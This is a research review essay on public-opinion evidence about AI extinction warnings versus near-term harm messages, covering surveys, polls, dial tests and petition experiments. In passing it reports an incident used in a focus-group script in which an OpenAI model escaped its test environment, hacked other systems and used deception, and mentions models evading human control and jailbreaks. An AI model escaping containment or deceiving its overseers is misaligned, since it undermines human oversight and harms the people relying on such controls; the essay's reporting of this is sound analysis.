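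Participants had to estimate how concerned they would have been without the text, which a control group would have shown. The wording also suggests that the reading should have had some effect. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", one was "no change" and one was "less concerned", so answers picked at random would show more concern 60% of the time. On Wilson's scoring, from −1 for less concerned to 3 for much more concerned, random answers would average 1.0, compared with the actual average of 1.5.

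The participants didn't all answer at random, and many may have become more worried, but we can't find out how many by subtracting 60 from 79. A control group that read about, say, the history of computers and then answered the same question would have shown how many people report more concern regardless of what they read.

Wilson assigned the Prolific participants to different texts, so his comparison between the texts is more informative than the 79%. The story about gradually losing control scored highest, with an average of 1.88, and the text about literal goals scored lowest, with 1.24. With only 25 people per text, though, differences this large could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Wilson also reports a "medium" effect size (Cohen's *f* = 0.228), which measures how much the four texts differed from one another. He interprets it as a moderate effect of reading the texts on concern, but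 it would be zero even if all four had greatly alarmed people, as long as they did so equally.

Demand effects may also have inflated the rises in Hoes and Gilardi's study, because people who have read five headlines about AI catastrophe can guess what the next questions are for. Their finding on distraction is less open to this problem, since few participants would suspect that the researchers hoped to see lower ratings for misinformation.

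### The attention of journalists and politicians

The critics were concerned with who sets the agenda as well as what the public thinks. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to build AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the talk a diversion by people who were themselves investing large sums in AI companies. These claims could be true even if extinction messages don't make the public less worried about bias.

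In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that extinction warnings have drawn politicians' attention away from proven harms. In this account, "AI risks" used to mean harms such as discrimination, and official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement signed by AI company leaders, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

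The order of events fits the distraction hypothesis, but it also fits von der Leyen wanting lighter rules for other reasons, such as competition with the United States. Companies also had strong reasons to lobby against the AI Act whether or not anyone mentioned extinction, and some publicly played down future risks. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, argued that current problems deserved full attention and dismissed many predictions about the future as speculative. It would be odd for an executive at one of the largest AI companies to want less talk of extinction if such talk were a trick to avoid regulation.

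Swoboda and colleagues break the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms into steps and find most of them poorly supported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. They note that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, but think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm about extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations working on it continued to receive funding.

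Swoboda and colleagues chose these examples to answer the critics, however. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit is harder for them to explain because it emphasised existential risk. They reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than local air pollution. They also concede that some trade-offs between current and future risks are likely in practice.

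*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 50.6% covered societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and bias. Only 7.2% covered existential risks. That share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%.

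Judging by these figures, extinction is unlikely to have pushed everyday harms out of the news. But a passing mention counts the same as a front-page story, and extinction may get a disproportionate share of front pages. An AI model classified the articles and often got the exact category wrong, and paywalls kept many articles out of the sample. Because the figures combine nearly three years of articles, they can't show whether coverage of bias fell when coverage of extinction rose.

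*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards. This is some evidence that coverage of AI's dangers can expand, so more stories about one danger needn't mean fewer about another. But the study also found more references to unspecified "AI risks". Such warnings could leave readers no better informed about biased software or extinction.

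Existential risk seems hardly to have reached the agenda in American states. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied the reports of 18 state committees set up to advise on AI. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals, while 44% discussed misinformation. The committees neglected many harms that researchers have documented and emphasised the benefits of AI instead. In Congress, both kinds of worry can arise in the same meeting. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April 2026 roundtable where fears of destruction came up alongside questions about pornographic deepfakes and officials putting sensitive data into chatbots.

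None of this evidence comes from an experiment, and there is no way to observe what would have happened in 2023 without the extinction statement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against extinction messages distracting individuals, but doesn't show how the messages affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Those could shift without any change in public opinion, because a few officials and funders decide them.

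The critics may have a better case when it comes to research itself. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that work labelled AI safety is overtaking work labelled AI ethics in mainstream research venues, and that none of 2,182 safety papers names Black communities among those harmed. Fear of extinction may have helped make safety a prestigious subject, but only 28 of those papers, or 1.3%, are about catastrophic risk. Safety papers typically describe attacks on models, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions) and harmful outputs.

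## Whether a framing changes support for regulation

Most people already want AI to be regulated, which leaves a message little room to raise support. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, and the average respondent in each country agreed that AI requires regulation. That same month, 85% of British adults said the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred voluntary guidelines, according to *UK Compass*, a report on British opinion by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights.

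A message has less room to raise support for a rule that most people already favor, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Suppose a message persuades a quarter of the people who don't yet support a rule. If 59% supported it beforehand, support rises by about 10 points, and an experiment needs about 340 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 86% supported it beforehand, support rises by only 3.5 points, and the experiment needs about 1,400 people in each group. A researcher with 500 people per group would probably conclude that the message worked for the first rule and failed for the second, even though it persuaded the same share of non-supporters in both cases.

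A yes-or-no question also misses changes in how strongly people support regulation. A message might turn a mild supporter into someone who votes based on the issue without changing the percentage who say yes.

### How the alternative changes the answer

How much room a framing has to change support depends on what the poll asks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, drawn from online panels that people choose to join. The institute, which studies public opinion on AI, ran the poll itself and names no outside funder. Many of the poll's questions made voters choose between two approaches.

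| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

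The ban would have applied to systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The poll found that 63% of voters chose it over no regulation but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards, so supporters and opponents of a ban could each quote it accurately. Support for keeping out data centres also fell, by 19 points, when the alternative included guardrails such as safety requirements and retraining for workers. The institute thinks voters who chose a ban over no regulation were mostly rejecting the lack of rules. That seems right, since the ban lost two thirds of its support when the alternative was mandatory standards.

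The institute also reports that a majority favoured federal oversight in each of eight framings, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. Most of the eight, though, are different proposals rather than different wordings of the same one. The highest figure is the share who preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and the lowest is the share who supported a plan for national-security testing. Government review of powerful models before release comes closest to being one proposal in several wordings, and support for it barely changed with the wording. A formal review had 65% support on its own, 68% chose a review like the one for new drugs over a light-touch approach, and 65% preferred a required review to a voluntary one.

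Extinction and near-term framings give different reasons for regulating AI, and none of the eight questions tested a change in the reason. The description of mandatory standards did mention extreme risks. Companies would have to stop their models from helping to make bioweapons and from evading human control. Some voters may have chosen standards because of those risks, while others may have disliked the alternative, which put all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

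### Messages about energy and jobs

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a randomised experiment on a current harm, AI's electricity use. They recruited 2,142 American adults on Prolific, with funding from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Some participants read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. Others read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and a control group read nothing. Each text credited its figures to either a scientist or a news report.

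Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a larger experiment on jobs, with funding from the Province of Bolzano in Italy. In October and November 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read one of three statements by a fictional politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician said that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The third statement combined the two.

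The table shows how each message changed support for regulation or intervention compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Message | Question | Support without a message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses a lot of energy | Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? (−100 to 100) | 41.7 | +5.4 |
| AI saves energy | Same question | 41.7 | −4.2* |
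| AI will destroy jobs | Should politicians intervene on automation and AI? | 64% | +6.7 points |
| AI could do both | Same question | 64% | +4.0 points |
| AI will create jobs | Same question | 64% | −2.6 points |

The energy result is weak. Its 95% interval is about zero to 11 points on a 200-point scale, and it is statistically significant by the usual test only because Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction in advance. The same text lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, more than five times its effect on support for regulation. Readers evidently believed the text, but it hardly changed what they wanted the government to do, perhaps because many already wanted stricter rules.

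Whether the text was credited to a scientist or to the news made little difference. Of the study's many outcomes, only the appeal of AI-enabled fridges clearly depended on the messenger. This was a weak test, because both versions gave the same figures and neither messenger had an obvious stake in AI. The result doesn't show that a warning would work equally well from a politician or the head of an AI company.

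The negative text was only about electricity, but it also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. Similarly, in Hoes and Gilardi's first study, headlines about extinction also raised ratings of AI's capacity for near-term harm. If a message about one danger can worsen people's view of AI as a whole, campaigners may not need to mention every danger to raise support for broad rules.

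The jobs experiment is the strongest evidence here that a message about near-term harm can increase support for government action. Support rose 6.7 points from 64%, a starting level that left room for an increase. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic about AI, as one would expect if the pessimists were already close to the highest level of concern.

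However, the pessimistic statement included a promise to protect workers, which may have persuaded people as much as the prediction did. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they read it more carefully than most people read a campaign message. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 people again and found no remaining difference between the groups. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect but could have missed one half as large. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, and either might have made participants forget a politician's statement about robots.

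Menon and Zhang tested the effect of timing alone in a March 2024 survey experiment, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Participants read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and those given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than the others. Menon and Zhang therefore doubt that making a threat feel closer will mobilise support for regulation. If near-term messages do raise support, it may be because the harms they describe are familiar or easy to believe rather than because they are imminent.

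### Extinction against near-term harm

Neither the energy experiment nor the jobs experiment included a message about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction messages with near-term ones in their headline experiments on distraction. Besides measuring perceptions of risk, they asked participants in Study 1 whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it. In Study 2, they also measured support for AI governance and policies. The article's main text reports no results for the petition questions or for support for governance and policies.

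Study 2 had 3,000 participants in four groups, so if everyone answered the policy questions, it was large enough to usually detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations between the extinction and near-term groups. The main text leaves out these results, but Hoes and Gilardi put their data and code in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can calculate the effects. Until someone reports them, the study doesn't provide evidence that extinction headlines do or don't increase support for regulation. The omission doesn't necessarily mean the result was null, and Study 3 dropped the policy questions, so it can't confirm whatever Study 2 found.

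No other experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned extinction and near-term arguments and reported support for regulation, though some are similar in part. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024, including survey experiments, but its aim was to find good ways to talk about AI's social implications, not to rank extinction against other dangers. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, measures support for AI regulation after participants watch different videos. Its other main outcomes are about jobs, income and wealth, so it seems more likely to add to the evidence on economic messages.

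Polls that ask people for their reasons can't show whether a framing changes support for regulation, because a reason people rate highly may not be one that would change their minds. In October 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, which favours a pause, asked Americans to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI. Its report, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, lists "replacement" and "extinction" among the top reasons.

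### A script that combines the framings

Campaigners can also use several framings in one message. The research firm Engagious tried this in July and August 2026 in dial tests, where focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women recorded their reactions moment by moment as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that starts with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to recent misbehaviour by AI, and then to catastrophes, including AI threatening humans by itself. The script ends with six policies, among them federal testing and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

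Engagious replaced two arguments between the rounds. In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. The second script instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

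The other new claim, that AI is dehumanising, replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber and scored much better. The old claim had done poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though they did worry about children.

Engagious also tested an opposing techno-optimist script, which did badly. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy, or its claims that AI would solve its own energy problem and be an endlessly patient tutor for children. But Engagious calls many of the script's arguments weak, and a well-funded opponent could find better ones. Some conservative men raised one themselves, that regulating American companies would do nothing to bind China.

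These findings are useful for drafting a script because focus groups can reveal why people reject an argument, but they don't measure how many members of the public would reject it or how much the script would increase support for a law. The published summary gives no participant numbers, scores or funding source. Besides making new arguments, the second script acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction, which may have made sceptical participants more willing to listen. Engagious therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story.

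In the first round, when the catastrophe argument did not yet persuade conservatives, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals in the second round doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. For policies like these, a campaign may gain more support by explaining how a rule would work than by making the danger sound worse.

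*UK Compass* found a similar pattern in British dial tests. Respondents rated five policy messages for persuasiveness, and the highest-rated ones named who was responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a concrete plan did well while people listened but poorly once they had thought about them. Such ratings are only a rough guide to whether a message changes people's minds.

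### Any rule or a particular rule

A message may raise support for the policy it points to and have little effect on support for others. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the text about saving energy in buildings raised support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, far more than either text changed support for environmental regulation. They suggest the close match between text and policy may be the reason. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention in general, but all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, which matched the statements only loosely. Support for a tax on robots, a policy aimed at job losses, differed clearly between the pessimistic and optimistic statements.

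This makes it easy to choose a policy question that favours one framing. An extinction message suggests a pause in AI development, while a message about chatbots harming teenagers suggests limits on children's use. An experiment that asks only about a pause favours the extinction message, because a reader can want children kept off chatbots and see no reason to stop research. Asking only about limits for children favours the near-term message, but support may already be too high for the advantage to show. British respondents in *UK Compass* favoured regulation on child safety by at least three to one. Asking whether AI should be regulated at all is fairer to both messages, but support for that is already so high that neither can raise it much.

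Support for a pause has more room to grow, although how much depends on the question. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37% must have supported both, even though a pause would rule out slow development. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 82% of voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Yet only 21% chose the ban on more powerful systems over mandatory standards. The first question covered only AI smarter than humans, not every system more powerful than today's, but it also let people agree without considering any other policy. An extinction message could easily increase agreement with a pause and still leave most people preferring standards.

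International agreements may be the best subject for testing whether extinction messages matter. A dangerous system built abroad could kill people everywhere, so an extinction framing gives countries a strong reason to act together, whereas a country can restrict children's use of chatbots by itself. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards, well below support for most domestic rules. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Putting safety ahead of innovation made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, but making it international rather than national added only about 3 points, and Americans had no clear preference between the two. Because opinion is so evenly balanced, an extinction message could shift it, and an experiment would be more likely to detect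 a change here than on whether AI needs rules.

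## What makes people willing to act

People who favour regulating AI put little pressure on a government until they act, for example by signing a petition, writing to a politician, donating or protesting. Two studies, one American and one British, have compared how well different AI harms motivate people to act, and extinction came last in both. That is a good reason to doubt that extinction messages will mobilise the general public. But the American study recorded which messages people found compelling rather than what they did, and the figures reported from the British study don't show whether people who read about extinction signed fewer petitions than others.

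### The best and worst of eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the American study on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 people from online panels. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

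Each respondent answered 15 maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average.

A simple way to score the answers is to subtract the number of times people picked a message as worst from the number of times they picked it as best. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once:

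| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Inequality | 15 | 35 | −20 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35 |

The scores add up to zero, because everyone picks one best and one worst. Unless all the messages tie, some must score above zero and others below, whether they would get every reader to write to a politician or get no one to do anything. If the researcher replaced the jobs and children messages with two much weaker ones, the extinction message could rise to the top without anyone changing their opinion of it.

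MaxDiff is good at separating messages that people would all rate 6 out of 7, so it's useful for choosing between drafts, but it can't show that any of them works. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so we can't tell from their test whether reading about jobs made anyone more willing to act or reading about extinction made anyone less willing.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score. It came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

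Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate in their lives. The weapons result doesn't fit this well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, even though most people have some personal experience of inequality and hardly anyone has any of such weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about global security probably raised the weapons score. Even so, a message about mass death can do better than one about an everyday problem, so the existential-risk messages may have done poorly for some reason other than the scale of the disaster.

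The number of messages limits the study more than the number of people does. Each theme has only three messages, so one that scores badly can lower the average a lot. This happened to mental health, where one message told a story about an AI therapist who "made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. A thousand respondents can show quite precisely how the three extinction messages compare with the other fifteen, but even ten thousand more wouldn't show how a fourth extinction message would do. The result for children is more reliable in this respect because its three messages all got similar scores.

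The test also doesn't show how a future-generations framing would rank, since that was not one of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for existential risk to "diffuse or long-term threats", but they didn't compare near and distant versions of the same threat.

The jobs message ranked first, but people who find it compelling may not campaign about jobs. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could choose the jobs message every time and respond by signing up for a course.

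### Why extinction appeals might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why warnings about extinction haven't mobilised the public.

People avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people respond by holding on to their existing view of the world and dismissing the reminder. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention and then make them avoid the subject.

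The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose AI's ability at some task doubles every four months. After three years it has doubled nine times and is 512 times as great. Someone who assumes that every four months adds the same amount as the first four would expect it to be only 10 times as great. A scenario in which AI improves itself and overtakes humanity within a few years sounds absurd to that person.

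The third is a lack of personal reference. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But a parent can easily imagine losing a child, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots drew such a strong public response.

They admit that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI. Some of their own results are also hard to reconcile with the explanations. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death at least as strongly as AI does, and when focus groups talked about children, they kept returning to two teenagers who had died. If people push away only thoughts of their own deaths, that could explain the focus groups but not the weapons result. Exponential growth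 bias could explain why people reject a detailed forecast of runaway AI, but readers don't have to extrapolate anything to understand a bare statement that AI could kill everyone.

Lack of personal reference is a more convincing explanation. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although no one had experienced such a war, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If this is right, extinction messages should become more effective as people see AI systems do alarming things. Engagious found something similar in its focus groups, where hearing about an AI model that escaped its test environment made catastrophe sound more plausible.

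Two simpler explanations could account for the same results. Many people don't believe AI will cause extinction, so they see no reason to campaign against it. Others may believe it but see nothing useful they could do. A parent can take a chatbot away from a child, and a town can refuse planning permission for a data centre, but it's much less obvious what one person can do about superintelligence. How a campaigner should respond depends on which explanation is right. If people avoid thinking about death, she should probably talk about something other than extinction. If they don't believe the danger is real, she should explain it, and if they feel helpless, she should tell them what they can do.

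Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, apart from a small peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about AI and suicide after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches measure behavior rather than stated intentions, but one burst of news in one month is weak evidence, and people may have searched for "AI regulation" because the articles mentioned it. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative and say that donations or membership figures would be better.

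### A British trial with a petition

A randomised trial can show whether reading about one harm makes people more willing to act than reading about another, which the MaxDiff test could not. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran such a trial, dated March 2026, with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, gives some of the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

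The gap between 100 and 14 is hard to interpret because the post doesn't explain how the lab scaled the index. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the best-performing harm at 100, in which case 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. It could mean that reading about extinction had 14% as much effect as reading about the environment. Or the lab could have taken several measures, scored the best harm on each as 100 and the worst as 0, and averaged the scores. That method can turn a small difference into a large gap. If average willingness ranged from 4.8 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, the harm at 4.8 would get 0 and the harm at 5.0 would get 100.

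The petition would be a better test, but the post gives only the overall share of people who signed. The index would be a poor guide to action if people who read about extinction signed as often as those who read about the environment. If they signed half as often, that would be much stronger evidence against extinction messages than anything in the MaxDiff test. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, the lab planned to randomise people among eight conditions and measure signing as well as intentions. If the final trial kept to that plan, each condition has about 430 people and the lab could report the share who signed in each, though a sample of that size might miss a difference of a few percentage points.

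According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were also more willing to act when harm was already happening or affected others they cared about. The anger result doesn't show that making people angry will get them to sign, because the trial randomised what people read, not how they felt. Someone who already distrusted technology companies may have been angrier from the start and more willing to sign anything critical of them.

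The post is not fully reliable on other people's research. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction leaves a story with no hero and no one to rescue, but that idea isn't in their article. A campaign planning to spend money based on the index should get the lab's own figures first.

Still, two tests run in different countries, by different organisations using different methods, both ranked extinction last, so bad wording alone is unlikely to explain the result. The top results were less consistent. Environmental harm ranked first on the British index but was not among the American themes, and jobs, which ranked first in America, scored just over half as much as environmental harm in Britain.

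The harm that people find most threatening may not be the one that gets them to act, either. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, a report on a protest, mentions Social Change Lab research in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. It doesn't specify whether this finding came from the same trial.

The forum post cites what people have done outside experiments as support for the index. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania, and the project was dropped. But these numbers are hard to compare, because signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march, and the Pennsylvanians were trying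 to stop something from being built near their homes.

The protest was about more than extinction. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Transformer's reporter found that protesters often mentioned data centres and water use, and met illustrators who were angry about AI companies using their work. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, while others talked about subjects such as corporate power. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people. The larger turnout could reflect the wider range of complaints, the second organiser or growing alarm about AI, but we can't tell which from a head count.

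### Attitudes and signatures

Both AI studies rely heavily on what people say about a message, so it matters how well such answers predict behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examined this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation.

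The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organisations behind the petitions. The effects were fairly consistent across the eight petitions, so a subject as grim as nuclear war doesn't seem to stop people from acting.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the conversations that changed people's attitudes the most also produced the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

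On their own, these correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. With only 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight, the interval around 0.18 is even wider. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so random error could easily hide a real connection.

A direct comparison between strategies is more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the AI to use plenty of facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by 12 points, about the same as the 13 for other instructions. In the second, the factual strategy was again among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of the eight at getting signatures. Helping people plan when and how they would act did better, as did starting with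 a small commitment and building up. A strategy that let the AI combine all the techniques did best.

This seems to conflict with *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which found across 317 studies that the message that did better on attitudes tended to do better on behaviour too. Both findings can be right, because persuading people with facts may be an exception. Hackenburg and colleagues compared ways of arguing for the same petition, and nobody has repeated their experiment with AI framings, which describe different dangers. They also measured support for the petition, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues asked for something closer to people's predictions about what would make them act.

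A climate study suggests that people are bad at predicting which messages will motivate them. Ganga Shreedhar, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics (LSE), led a randomised trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users. People who were asked what kind of climate message would motivate them said a gentle and polite one. But according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, urgent messages that told people what to do, with pictures of floods and other damage, worked better on Facebook. People were wrong even about what would get them to click on an advert, which is a small step. Respondents who put extinction last or jobs first in a MaxDiff test could also be wrong about what would motivate them.

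Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. Political scientists likewise distinguish between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Most people already favour regulating AI, so a campaign that wants people to write to politicians mainly needs to mobilise supporters. Its messages should be judged by how many existing supporters act after reading them, rather than by how many sceptics they win over.

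Seven minutes of paid conversation is far more attention than most campaigns get, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage at all is the harder problem. If so, a message's ability to catch attention, which neither AI study measured, could matter more than how persuasive it is to people who are paid to read it.

### Letters from the future

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a message about AI and future generations makes people act, but climate researchers have tested a similar message. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 1,654 American parents one of three texts: a factual report on climate change, a letter from an unnamed person living in the future, or a letter that seemed to come from the parent's own future child. Both kinds of letter were written by an AI. They raised empathy for future generations but had no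 detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity.

The letters were compared with a factual report, so they may have had some effect, but no more than the report did. A letter from one's own child is probably as personal as an appeal to the future can be, yet donations were about the same as after the report. The longtermist exercises tested by Law, Syropoulos and their colleagues had a similar problem, because they raised moral concern more reliably than donations or policy support.

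Thinking about the future can motivate people when they picture themselves in it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) compared ways of making climate change feel relevant to people and those around them. Sinclair told Anthropocene Magazine that the most effective way was to guide people to imagine the future of climate change, especially scenarios involving themselves and people close to them (*Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act. Why?*, 2025). This supports the explanation that extinction appeals lack personal reference. It also suggests a way to fix them, since an extinction message can be about the reader's own family as easily as about humanity. However, the study asked people what they planned to do and share, which may not predict what they do.

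A larger American experiment suggests that showing people that action works makes them more willing to act. Researchers tested 17 ways of encouraging collective action on climate, such as joining a demonstration or writing to a representative, on more than 30,000 people. According to Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *How to motivate collective action on climate*, the most effective one included examples of earlier campaigns that had changed public policy. This fits the idea that some people ignore extinction warnings because they feel helpless. Researchers could easily add a past success, such as a treaty on nuclear weapons, to a message about AI extinction and see whether more people act.

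### What people would be acting for

A message about children or data centres might produce more signatures than one about extinction without doing much to prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to reduce catastrophic risk, hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help control more dangerous systems. But they acknowledge that politicians could settle for age limits on chatbots, which might calm the public without reducing the larger danger.

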